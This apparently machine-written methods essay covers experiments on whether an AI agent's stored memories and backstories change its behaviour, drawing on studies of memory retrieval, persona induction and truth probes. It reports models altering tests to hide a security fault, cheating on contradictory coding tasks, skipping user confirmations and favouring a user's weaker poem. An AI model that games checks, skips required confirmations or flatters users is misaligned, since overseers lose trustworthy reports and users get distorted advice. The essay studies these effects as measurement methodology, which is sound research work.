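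| Model | No memory | Transcript | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Sonnet 4.6 applied the payment configuration without comment in all 10 runs that included the note from one deletion chore, and never applied it when the note was absent. Comparing choices can detect this kind of unstated influence, whereas counting the memories that an agent mentions would miss it.

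A note can also affect a choice on a different subject. A user told Opus 4.8 that she had stopped showing people her knitting because she felt picked apart, and that a close friend had moved abroad. Later she showed it two poems, said which was hers, and asked which was better. Without a memory, Opus 4.8 chose her poem in 0 of 40 replies. With notes from such conversations, it chose her poem in 26 of 40, and with the knitting note it did so in all 4 replies. Liang and colleagues varied the order of the poems, so order cannot explain the change.

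The knitting note doesn't mention poems, but it is still partly relevant because it includes the advice "Don't evaluate or 'size up' what she shares." The comparison also lacks a neutral note, so this example alone can't show whether the content of the memory matters or only its presence. Across 200 pairs in which the user's poem was the weaker one, notes asking for kindness made all five Claude models choose it more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Liang and colleagues also had agents write notes about users who wanted strict criticism. On pairs in which the user's poem was the stronger one, those notes made all five models choose it less often. The two kinds of note had opposite effects, so the presence of a note alone can't explain both results.

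The memories in the poem experiment describe the user's life, though, and the permission notes record what the user wants. Both cases show that remembered text can influence an unprompted choice, but neither is evidence that an agent's own past shapes its character.

Another experiment in the study comes closer. The agent spent ten sessions repairing outdated software tests, where changing the test was correct, and kept a note on what it had done. Liang and colleagues then gave it 50 cases in which the test was right and the code was wrong, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 82.3% of runs with its note, Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it hid the fault, compared with 3.2% of runs without a memory and 0.8% with full transcripts of the same ten sessions.

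The transcripts recorded the same events, so for Sonnet 5 the events alone were not enough. The effect probably depended on the general rule the model had written in its note. Transcripts did raise Sonnet 4.6's rate, from 11.0% to 44.7%. Wren's memory might contain the event ("forty clients paid twice") or a rule drawn from it ("always check the ledger"). If the file contains both, a change in behaviour may come from the rule, which Wren would follow even if the March event had never happened. The experimenter should also test a version that contains only the event.

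### Writing down the prediction

Before the first run, the experimenter should write down which choice each event in the history is expected to change, in which direction, and which choices it should not affect. For Wren, the list might look like this, using one event from the fabricated history and one invented for this example.

| Event | Choice it should change | Direction | Choices it should leave alone |
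|---|---|---|---|
| Wren sent invoices unchecked and forty clients paid twice | Opening the ledger before sending invoices | More often | Copying the calendar before an edit |
| Wren overwrote the calendar and the practice lost a week of appointments | Copying the calendar before an edit | More often | Opening the ledger before sending invoices |
| Dr Hale told Wren to stop asking before it moved routine appointments | Asking before moving an appointment | Less often | Asking before deleting a patient's record |

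Without such a list, almost any result can look like a confirmation. If Wren checks the ledger and sends the invoices late, the experimenter can say that what happened in March made it careful. If it sends them early, she can say that the same events made it anxious to put things right. Some differences will also arise by chance, and she can easily think of an explanation for each one afterwards.

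The last column shows whether the influence is specific to the event. If the invoice disaster also makes Wren copy the calendar, the history has only made it generally cautious. Effects can easily spread like this. Liang and colleagues formed their permission notes only in coding chores, yet Sonnet 4.6 skipped the confirmation about as often in everyday tasks (79%) as in coding tasks (81%). An experimenter who finds such a spread should report that the history had an effect but her specific prediction failed, and she shouldn't widen the prediction after seeing the data.

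Someone who has not seen any of the agent's replies should list what each event ought to change, and a second person should do the same independently. If they disagree about an event, a test of that event will be hard to interpret whatever the result.

The chosen behaviour also needs a baseline rate that can rise or fall noticeably. If Wren already opens the ledger in 98% of runs with an empty memory, no history can raise the rate by more than 2 percentage points. Opus 4.8 never chose the user's poem, so that task could reveal a shift towards the poem but not away from it. A short pilot with an empty memory can identify such tasks before they use up the budget.

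### Scoring the runs

The best behaviours to measure are those a program can score. For example, a program can check the tool log to see whether Wren opened the ledger before it sent the invoices, and nobody has to interpret Wren's tone. Liang and colleagues had the models answer the poem question with a single letter, and they scored the software repairs by running the final test beside the faulty code. Programs that search for exact words are less reliable. In the self-introductions that Zhao and Zhao collected, an exact search for the mission statement found it in none of the 48, but it would have missed any paraphrase. Such a search can also count "I am not Wren" as a correct use of the name.

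Free text usually needs a judge, and researchers often use another language model. These judges can be too generous. In 42 of the responses from the first set of identities, the line required to name the correct plan was missing or named the wrong one. The judge's instructions were to give such responses no credit. The first judge, Sol, gave some credit to all 42. A later judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, gave credit to 28, and Claude Opus 5 gave credit to none.

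Astra and Claude Opus 5 graded the same 768 responses and agreed on only 48.3% of them, and Claude's average on the main score was 12.5 percentage points lower. Sol was clearly better than Luna as an agent under Astra's grades, where the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, but not under Claude's. Zhao and Zhao disclose that they chose Astra as their main judge after seeing some of its grades. It is safer to choose the judge before collecting any grades, and to have people score a sample.

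People also find influence harder to score than recall. Jia and colleagues asked ten people to label 90 responses without telling them which system had produced each one. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the people's agreement with one another was 0.61 for natural replies and 0.85 for direct answers. The judge model matched the majority label on 93.3% of the direct answers but only 80% of the natural replies.

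A judge with a 20% error rate can make a real difference look much smaller. Suppose Wren actually shows the behaviour in 60% of runs with its own history and 40% with a fabricated one, and the judge mislabels 20% of the runs that show the behaviour and 20% of those that don't. The measured rates will be 56% and 44%, so the difference shrinks from 20 points to 12, and the experimenter needs nearly three times as many runs to detect it.

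A judge's errors do more harm if they depend on the history. A judge who knows that a reply came from the Wren with the invoice disaster may read ordinary politeness as caution. Blind scoring hides which history produced each reply, but the reply itself may reveal it, for instance by mentioning March. Using the tool log avoids this problem. Where the behaviour can only be measured from text, the judge should score replies from every history, and from a Wren with no memory, against the same list of predictions. In the study by Jia and colleagues, replies produced without a memory still passed 8.71% of the probes, so memory isn't needed to explain a pass rate of that size.

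Repeated runs can make a result look more precise than it is. Liang and colleagues ran each model 600 times with notes from the software repairs, but used only six different notes. Opus 4.8 hid the fault in 7.2% of runs after one repair session, 8.0% after five, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen. If the 600 runs were independent, the 95% interval for ten sessions would be about 4 points either side, and the peak would look real. But Liang and colleagues warn that their repeated episodes are not independent samples. If a rule in just one of the six notes made the model always hide the fault when it otherwise never would, the rate would rise by almost 17 points. More runs with the same notes would not reduce this uncertainty. Zhao and Zhao collected only one response per condition, so they could not tell a stable habit from chance.

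Some runs end before the agent makes the choice being measured, and how they are counted can change the result. Liang and colleagues also used a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. They counted any run that hit the limit of 300 messages as not cheating. Counted this way, Fable 5's cheating rate rose only from 18% to 19% with the notes, but among finished runs it rose from 22% to 34%. For Opus 4.7, the rate rose by 19 points across all runs but by only 7 points among finished runs, from 88% to 95%.

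Comparing only the finished runs may still give a biased result, because the notes also changed how often runs finished, so the finished runs with and without a note may differ in other ways. The same problem could arise with Wren if its memory of March made it reread the ledger until time ran out. The experimenter should decide in advance how to count such runs and report how many there were under each history.

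## Confirming that the history reaches the model

Unless someone has trained the model on its logs, a stored event can affect a choice only if text about the event is in the prompt when the model makes that choice. That text may be the memory entry itself, a summary of it, or something the agent wrote earlier in the session after reading it. Suppose the experimenter deletes the March entry from Wren's memory, runs the October invoices a few hundred times, and finds that Wren checks the ledger as often as before. If the harness never put the entry in the prompt, the runs with and without it used the same prompt, and the result is not evidence about whether the March event affects Wren's behaviour.

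### What to log

Opening the memory file does not show what the model received, because the harness can shorten, rewrite or omit stored text before sending it. OpenClaw's *CLI backends*, a documentation page about running agents through a separate command-line program such as Anthropic's Claude Code, documents a default limit of 12,288 characters on how much earlier conversation the harness includes when it has to start a new session from an old transcript. Add-on code can also replace words in the system prompt and the user's message before they reach the model. The page's example changes a red basket to a blue one. A later version of the page describes a harness that adds recent events to the front of a user's message when a session resumes, but leaves the stored copy unchanged.

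The experimenter therefore needs the requests themselves. She can record them with a logging proxy, a small program that sits between the harness and the model's provider and saves every request in full. She then searches every saved request for the text of the March entry, because an invoice run takes several calls to the model and the entry might be present when Wren plans the work but missing when it sends the emails. If the provider stores the conversation on its own side, as Anthropic's beta feature does, the outgoing request doesn't contain the whole prompt, so the ordinary stateless interface is a better choice for these experiments.

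She should also record which entries the retrieval step selected, with their scores and the search text. If the March entry is missing from a request, this record shows whether it scored just below the cutoff or was never in the store.

Finally, she should note whether the entry appears in the system prompt, an earlier message or the output of a search tool, and what label the harness gave it. Models may give the same words more weight in the system prompt than elsewhere. If one history is in the system prompt and the other comes from a search, a difference in behaviour could be due to their positions rather than their content.

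### The agent that stopped speaking as Paul

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul stopped speaking as Paul because of a fault in its harness. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 with a customised OpenClaw harness, and its user talked to it on Discord. Between conversations, the harness sent it "heartbeats", scheduled messages prompting it to check whether anything needed doing. After a series of these, the user sent an ordinary greeting, and the agent replied by referring to Paul as someone else and claiming that it could not message the user on Discord. When the user pointed out that they were reading its messages there, it went back to talking as Paul.

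Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona. He tested this 46 times with the persona in the system prompt throughout, including a word-for-word replay of the incident, and saw no failures. The actual fault was in the harness's source code, which supplied the persona when starting a session but not when resuming one. A logging proxy confirmed this in a two-turn session. The system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while all 21 messages of the conversation history remained. Checking the persona file or rereading the chat would not have revealed the fault, because both were intact.

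Fraile Navarro then used the fault as an experimental treatment. He counted three kinds of failure: answering a human with the fixed acknowledgement meant for heartbeats, not recognising the Discord channel, and treating Paul as someone else ("identity dissociation").

| Before the test message | Persona prompt on the test turn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 15 heartbeats | Absent | At least one failure in 37 of 40 sessions |
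| 1 to 15 heartbeats | Present | At least one failure in 0 of 20 sessions |
| A human exchange rich in details of the persona | Absent | Dissociation in 0 of 20 sessions |
| A turn without the persona prompt | Restored | First-person speech as Paul in 5 of 5 sessions |

In a separate test, restoring the prompt for the test message prevented failure in all 10 sessions. Without the prompt, all 10 sessions failed after a single heartbeat, so more heartbeats did not make failure more likely.

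The missing 17,000 or so characters contained the persona, the heartbeat instructions and information about the channel, so an agent without them might fail to recognise Discord only because it lacked the channel information. Fraile Navarro partly addressed this by restoring the prompt without the line that named the channel, which again rescued 10 of 10 sessions. However, the persona and the heartbeat instructions disappeared together, so the instructions may account for part of the effect. The experiment also removed the persona text instead of moving it, so it can't show whether the text would have worked in an ordinary message.

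Users would have had difficulty seeing the failures because the old delivery software removed heartbeat acknowledgements before showing a reply. By Fraile Navarro's count, 9 of the 37 failed replies would have vanished, and another 19 would have lost the acknowledgement that revealed the fault. An experimenter should therefore save the model's raw replies as well as the requests.

### Represented and enacted identity

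Fraile Navarro's explanation is that a prompt can represent an identity without the model enacting it. Paul was represented in all of these sessions, because the conversation history contained information about him, but the model enacted him only when it used "I" to mean Paul. A reply such as "that message is for Paul" shows that the model had received the information about him, even though it did not enact him.

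Ordinary conversation can hide whether an agent has its persona prompt. In one follow-up, Fraile Navarro left the name "Paul" out of the test message. None of the ten agents without the persona prompt treated Paul as someone else, but when he asked them directly who they were, all ten identified themselves as Claude. In the main experiment, contradicting the agent, as the original user had done, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 failed sessions. In a larger follow-up, he asked agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 controls that had kept the prompt.

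Those last figures come from a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the coders disagreed. Agents with the prompt tended to say they were Paul, with Opus 4.5 running underneath. Under the original scheme, three language-model coders counted from 6 to all 17 of the controls as Paul. Under a second scheme, a reply counted only if the agent claimed to be Paul without mentioning the model, and no reply in either group qualified. Under the final scheme, the coders judged which identity "I" referred to, and all three classified every reply the same way. The main conclusion does not depend on this final scheme, which matters because choosing a scheme after seeing the replies usually weakens a result. Under the original scheme, the registered judge counted 15 of the 17 controls as Paul and none of the 18 agents in the other group, and the two groups differed for every coder.

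The most informative comparison for persona histories is between sessions that all lacked the persona prompt. In these sessions, 8 of 10 agents treated Paul as someone else after a single heartbeat, but none of 20 did after a human exchange rich in details of the persona. Remembered conversation could therefore sustain the persona without the prompt, but whether it did depended largely on what the conversation contained.

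This still does not show a history-specific effect. Heartbeats and human exchanges differ in speaker, subject and the amount of information about Paul, and Fraile Navarro notes that he can't separate the effect of automation from that of the lack of identity content. He also did not test a fabricated conversation with the same profile. The agent may have continued as Paul because its recent messages were in Paul's voice, in which case an invented exchange in that voice would have had the same effect.

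All these results come from one model family and one harness, with 5 to 40 sessions per condition. Zero failures in 20 sessions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. Fraile Navarro ran the heartbeats in quick succession, so the experiments don't show what happens over days or weeks.

OpenClaw's developers have since fixed the fault, though Fraile Navarro reports that the old behaviour remains available as a legacy mode. The earlier version of OpenClaw's page also shows a sample configuration that sends the system prompt only at the start of a session. This reproduces Paul's problem unless the command-line program keeps the prompt for later turns. In an experiment on Wren, the same fault could make two histories look equally ineffective, because a default assistant would read both as records about somebody called Wren.

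### How closely agents follow retrieved records

Once a record is in the prompt, an agent may follow it closely. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents whose memories pair earlier tasks with what the agent did. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one classifies attacks on networked devices. For each new task, the harness retrieved one to four records of similar tasks as examples. The more the new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, and found the same pattern in the driving agent with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

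The correlation alone is weak evidence that agents copy their records. Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so an agent that ignored its memory could show the same correlation. For the driving agent, the appendix describes the output score as closeness to the correct path, which would measure accuracy rather than copying.

Xiong and colleagues provide better evidence by substitution. They kept the driving agent's retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with the correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so the content of the examples was influencing its plans. The quality of the stored records mattered for the health-record agent too. It answered 38.9% of questions correctly when its memory accepted new work only if it matched the known answer, 13.0% when it accepted all new work, and 16.9% with a fixed set of 100 records. The agent that classifies attacks scored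 63.3%, 60.0% and 60.3% under the same three conditions, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

Some records had little influence on the agents' output even when the old task closely matched the new one. Xiong and colleagues add in the published version that even records of apparently correct work can be unhelpful or misleading as examples.

These records are worked examples, not a persona history, but Wren's memory contains similar material. If retrieval brings up the log of September's invoice run, Wren may repeat the logged steps, whether or not they include a ledger check. It would then be copying a procedure, and the disaster in March may have had no effect on its behaviour. The saved requests show which other records reached the model alongside the March entry, so the experimenter can hold them constant.

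### When a null result means only that retrieval failed

A record can be in the memory store but missing from the prompt. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, includes a character, Amara, who writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. Asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe". The store contained the hometown condition, but the retrieved entries mentioned only "certain visits to places". Someone who saw only the answer might conclude that the model had ignored Amara's history.

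Retrieval often fails to put the relevant history in the prompt. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) tested nine combinations of storage and retrieval on 1,540 questions about long conversations. Between 11% and 46% of questions failed because the retrieved entries lacked the necessary information, including cases where the store had lost the detail. Only 4% to 8% failed even though the prompt contained at least one relevant entry. The study used one model, GPT-5-mini, and asked direct questions, which make a relevant memory easier to find and use than an ordinary task does. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) required agents to fill in the details of a task from memory. Missed retrieval was still the largest category of error for strong systems, but failures to use retrieved evidence rose substantially as the systems improved.

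An agent can pass a recall test and still fail to retrieve the relevant history during a task, because a question about the past and a practical request lead to different searches. An agent asked "What went wrong in March?" will probably retrieve the March entry, but if it is told "Please send the October invoices", it may retrieve only the September run.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, measured how often this happens with memories of users' preferences. They examined 722 cases in which an agent using the Mem0 memory system stated a user's preference correctly when asked but did not act on it in a related task. They reran each task with the original conversation excerpt in the prompt. If the agent still failed, they replaced the excerpt with a plain statement of the preference, such as that the user has a pollen allergy.

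| What made the agent act on the preference | Diagnosis | Share of the 722 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The original excerpt | Retrieval had missed it | 30.7% |
| Only the plain statement | The agent had not extracted it from the excerpt | 53.0% |
| Neither | The agent had not applied it | 16.2% |

When the user had stated the preference outright, missed retrieval accounted for 48.7% of the failures. Feng and colleagues inferred these causes from the outcomes, and inserting an excerpt by hand may also make it more prominent. A log of what Mem0 retrieved would identify the misses directly. Still, an experimenter who relied on a recall test would have concluded that memory was working in all 722 cases.

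Occasional retrieval also makes a real effect look smaller. Suppose the March entry raises Wren's rate of checking from 40% to 60% when it is in the prompt, but retrieval selects it in only a quarter of invoice runs. The overall rate will be 45%, so the 20-point effect will look like 5 points. With 80% power and the usual 5% threshold, the experimenter would need about 1,530 runs per history, rather than 94, to detect it. With a few hundred runs she would probably find no clear difference, and could wrongly conclude that the history has no effect on Wren's behaviour.

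To fix this, she should insert the entry by hand in every run of one arm, and a control text in the same position in every run of the other. That comparison measures how the entry affects Wren once it is in the prompt. Discarding the runs in which retrieval missed the entry could bias the result, because retrieval may succeed mostly on tasks that resemble the March disaster, and Wren might be more careful on those anyway. A second comparison, with retrieval switched on, measures how much the entry affects Wren in normal use. If only the first comparison shows an effect, she can check the retrieval log to see whether the entry was missing from the prompt when Wren decided whether to open the ledger.

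## Finding out how easily the persona can be induced

Even if the saved requests confirm that the March entry was in the prompt when Wren opened the ledger, Wren might have made the same check if the prompt had contained one line of description, a few facts or an invented backstory instead of that entry. The main alternative to any explanation of an agent's behaviour by its past is therefore that the persona is easy to induce, and an experimenter can measure how easy before editing the agent's memory.

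### A ladder of inputs

She starts the model with almost no information about the persona, adds more in steps, and measures the same behaviours after each step. For Wren, the steps could be the name alone, the profile, a short invented backstory and a long one. The earlier comparisons all kept the persona file, but the first step here removes it and leaves only "You are Wren". The model, the tools and the request for the October invoices stay the same. She compares the rates at each step with those measured when the model has both the persona file and Wren's own history.

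The numbers below are invented and assume 100 runs per row. In this example, Wren's real memory also records that since April it has sent Dr Hale one test invoice before each invoice run.

| Material in the prompt | Makes a dry remark | Opens the ledger first | Sends a test invoice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 8 | 22 | 1 |
| Profile | 85 | 30 | 1 |
| Profile and short invented backstory | 84 | 52 | 2 |
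| Profile and long invented backstory | 88 | 58 | 2 |
| Profile and own history | 87 | 62 | 45 |

The dry remarks appear as soon as the model has the profile, and none of the backstories makes them more common. The rate of opening the ledger rises most with the short backstory, even though its events have nothing to do with invoices. That increase is 22 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 35, and the other changes in the column are too small to distinguish from chance with 100 runs. The test invoice hardly ever appears without Wren's own history. Some behaviours are therefore easier to induce than others, and an agent whose manner is easy to induce can still have habits that are not.

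As in any comparison between histories, each backstory needs a neutral text of the same length as a control, and each step needs several backstories. Questions about the agent's past are a poor measure here because, as He and Yu point out, an agent can improvise plausible autobiographical answers from a profile.

Whoever writes the backstories may also add traits by accident. Two of the settings in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) correspond to steps on this ladder. One is a list of sex, age, education and income, and the other is a description of 120 to 150 words that a model wrote from that list. The model had to include a personality, hobbies, a most memorable experience and a current life goal. If the longer text changes behaviour, the cause could be the invented personality rather than the invented experience. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025)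 has a better design for this purpose. It presents the same 65 survey answers either as a list or as a life story written by GPT-4o, so the traits stay the same as long as GPT-4o adds none of its own.

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, gave seven chat models 100 open-ended questions from real users and varied how detailed the persona was. The lowest level had no persona, and the next gave an occupation in one sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher." Further levels added basic demographics, then education, income, religion and politics, and finally a life narrative of roughly 150 words. All the levels with personas described the same 20 people. Yao extracted the opinions from the replies and measured the average difference in meaning between them.

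On most models, the occupation alone produced most of the total gain in diversity. Adding basic demographics reduced diversity on three models, and the further attributes changed it by an average of only 0.004. Adding the narrative then raised it somewhat on all seven models. Part of the gain from occupations comes from the experiment's design, because the model answered one prompt 20 times without personas but 20 different prompts with occupations. Yao's measure describes how much the personas differ from one another, so a life story could change what one teacher says without making the group of 20 any more diverse.

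### Backstories for simulated survey respondents

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) were the first to condition a model on whole life stories, in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. Their method, Anthology, uses base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained as assistants. They prompted these models with open-ended requests such as "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person life stories. Since a story may not mention the narrator's age or income, they had the model answer demographic questions several times as each narrator and used the answers to estimate a probability for each trait.

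Moon and colleagues then matched each real survey respondent with a story. They scored each pairing by multiplying the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's traits. If a narrator has a 90% chance of being over 65 and a 50% chance of having a low income, the story scores 0.45 for a respondent with both traits. The better of their two matching methods gave each respondent the highest-scoring story, even if another respondent had it too. They then added the respondent's actual traits to the end of the story and had the model answer the survey.

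The human data came from three national surveys by the Pew Research Center, with six to eight questions from each. The baselines gave the model the same kind of demographic information without a story, either as a short biography ("Bio") or as questions and answers ("QA"). The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of human and simulated answers. To calculate it, multiply each amount of probability that must move by how far it moves along the answer scale, and find the minimum total that turns one distribution into the other. A lower distance means the simulated answers are closer to the human ones.

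| Model and method | Food and medicine | Politics | AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, Bio | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, QA | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Llama-3-70B, backstory | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, Bio | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, QA | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, backstory | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

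Moon and colleagues conclude that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods. Its backstories beat both baselines on Llama, by 3% to 10% over the better one, but on Mixtral, Bio was closer to the human answers on two of the three surveys. On one of those two, a variant in which the model wrote each story from the respondent's demographics did better than Bio, with a distance of 0.215 from the human answers.

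In the paper, the abstract's larger figures, improvements of up to 18% and 27%, are the differences between good matching and random matching. Random matching attaches a respondent's traits to somebody else's life story. It came closer than anything else in the study to holding the traits fixed while changing the story, and on the food and medicine survey it did worse than Bio on both models (0.270 against 0.254, and 0.274 against 0.260). The content of the story therefore influenced the answers. But a random story may contradict the traits appended to it, as when a retired farmer's memories are given the age and income of a young lawyer. The result therefore can't show whether two stories that both fit the traits would lead to different answers.

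The stories in Anthology were also invented, and matching them to respondents' demographics was enough to produce whatever gain there was. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026), which uses similar backstories, treats each persona's traits as probabilities because one story can fit a range of people. *Anamnesis* (2026) has since turned the method into a public platform with a database of stories indexed by demographics, where researchers can choose stories to suit the population they want to simulate.

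### Longer and more consistent backstories

Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, tested whether a longer story ties a model more closely to a persona. They had base models answer interview questions from an oral-history project one at a time, with the earlier answers in the prompt. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or contained irrelevant material such as computer code. This produced about 40,000 interviews, averaging about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) each.

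Kang and colleagues compared the simulated respondents with participants in three studies of American partisans. The studies measured how Democrats and Republicans rate each other, how willing each side thinks the other is to subvert democracy, and how each side believes the other sees it. People tend to exaggerate the other side's hostility, and a model that has learned only the stereotype of a Democrat might not reproduce this. The baselines were QA, Bio, a second-person biography ("Portray"), Anthology, and a method that had GPT-4o reason from expert-style notes on each persona.

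One measure in the study of mutual ratings was the hostility gap, for example the difference between how Democrats and Republicans rate Democrats. Among humans, the gap for Democrats was 1.63. Four of the methods can be ranked by the amount of material they use.

| Model | QA | Portray | Anthology | Long interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 0.05 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 1.26 |
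| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

The long interview brought the gap closest to the human value on three models, and the shorter Anthology story did so on both versions of Qwen. The shorter story produced nearly all the gain on Mistral-Small, while on Mixtral the gain appeared only with the interview. A ladder built for one model therefore may not hold for another. QA and Portray contain the same demographic traits, yet changing from one to the other raised the gap from 0.05 to 0.44 on Mistral-Small and lowered it on Mixtral. Some of the benefit of a backstory could likewise come from its form rather than its content.

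The interviews also brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one. On Mistral-Small, the Wasserstein distance for Democrats was 0.174 with QA, 0.103 with Anthology and 0.080 with the interviews. The GPT-4o method came close to the human average, but its answers were far too uniform. This uniformity inflated its standardised effect for Democrats to 3.6, compared with 2.2 for people, because that measure divides the gap by the spread of the answers.

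Kang and colleagues then varied the interviews, using Mistral-Small and the study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them. Raising the average length from 598 to 2,107 words brought the simulated answers closer to the human ones. Rejecting inconsistent answers reduced the Wasserstein distance by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans. Coherence therefore seems to matter, but the filter also removed stray code and other junk text, which may have helped for simpler reasons.

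Neither study separates the narrative from the traits it reveals. A longer interview recounts more events, but it also reveals more about the narrator's religion, temper and politics, and a plain list of those traits might have worked as well. To test this, a researcher could extract every trait from an interview, give one model only the list, and give another model a different life story with the same traits. Both studies also used base models. Moon and colleagues chose them because they found that models trained as assistants respond to backstories in a uniformly positive and helpful way. Wren, like most agents, would run on an assistant model.

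An experiment with real people suggests that an assistant model may learn mostly about a person's traits from their life story. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a model interview 46 adults, who then answered 25 questions about moral and practical dilemmas. GPT-5 predicted each person's answers with 40.0% accuracy from the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person. Choosing the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%. The transcripts did, however, raise the share of people whose Myers-Briggs personality type GPT-5 identified within two guesses from 32.6% to 54.3%.

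For 85% of the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice dilemmas, an auditing model found nothing in the transcript that favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. So the interviews contained information about character but little about these decisions. Accuracy doesn't measure causal influence, though. A transcript could change many of GPT-5's answers without changing its accuracy, by correcting as many as it made wrong.

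### Personas from a few harmless facts

A model can also take on a persona that nobody has named or described. The idea came from work on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on archaic bird names made it speak like someone from the nineteenth century. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether text in the prompt could have a similar effect without any training.

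They put up to 32 questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life in the prompt, with the answers in the first person, and then asked the model who it was. The answers gave facts that were harmless on their own, such as his birthplace, favourite music and daily habits. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of responses that identified the speaker as Hitler rose steeply at around six facts and was close to 100% by 15. GPT-4.1's share levelled off at about 90%. The persona also affected responses on unrelated subjects. Llama's average score for acceptable answers to 38 questions on topics such as ethics and daily life fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

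Berczi and colleagues explain the steep rise by treating each fact as evidence about who is speaking. In a simplified version of their model, each fact multiplies the odds of a persona by the same factor. If the odds start at 1 to 4,096 and each fact multiplies them by four, the probability is 6% after four facts, 50% after six and 94% after eight. An experimenter who tested only four facts and then eight would see a sudden change and might credit it to the last four, although all eight multiplied the odds equally.

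*I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* proposes a similar mechanism, in which a model infers what kind of speaker produced the text in its context and continues in line with the behaviour shown there. Both accounts imply that a history can select a character that the model learned in training.

The failures support this interpretation. When placed in the prompt, lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no persona, even with 90 examples, although the earlier fine-tuning research had used the same lists. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these lists don't point to any coherent character in the training data. No model has read about Wren in training, so Wren's diary can't identify Wren as the facts identified Hitler. It can still suggest a familiar type, such as the conscientious office assistant, and that may be enough to produce much of Wren's manner. The model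 has to get habits such as the test invoice from the diary itself.

One reader who tried to reproduce the result found that Llama often commented on the facts as if they described somebody else. In reply, the researchers agreed that a persona induced this way is "largely role-play", because the model often recognises that the user wants it to adopt a character.

### What the model says and what it represents

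Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, investigated how deep such role-play goes. They studied 15 historical personas, of which ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they collected false statements the persona would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, and false statements on similar topics the persona would have rejected.

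They induced each persona in four ways:

- a system prompt that gave the character's name, era, style of speech and limits of knowledge
- up to 32 first-person biographical facts in the prompt, without the name, following Berczi and colleagues
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice
- character training, which trains the model to prefer in-character answers based on a short written description of the character, and then on self-descriptions in its voice

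The system prompt was the easiest way to induce the persona. With it, Llama 3.3 70B answered questions about its name, birthplace and occupation as the persona in 100% of samples, compared with 98.4% after fine-tuning. Its answers about biographical facts were much less reliable.

| Biographical facts | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as the persona | 0% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 25.1% | 46.9% | 50.4% |

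Individual figures differed widely from the averages. With 32 facts, the more famous figures reached 80% to 100% and some obscure ones stayed at zero. The Hitler result was therefore close to a best case for induction from facts.

Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to look beyond the model's words. A truth probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using the numbers inside a model as it processes them. If role-playing Darwin changed only what the model said, the probe should still score his mistaken beliefs as false.

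Most scores fell when the model took on a persona, but they fell less for the persona's false beliefs than for other falsehoods. With 32 facts, for example, scores at one layer of Llama fell by 0.50 for the persona's beliefs and by 1.38 for the other falsehoods, a gap of 0.88. At a later layer, where the probe was more reliable, the gap was 0.46 with the 32 facts, 0.86 with the system prompt, 0.93 after fine-tuning and 0.56 after character training.

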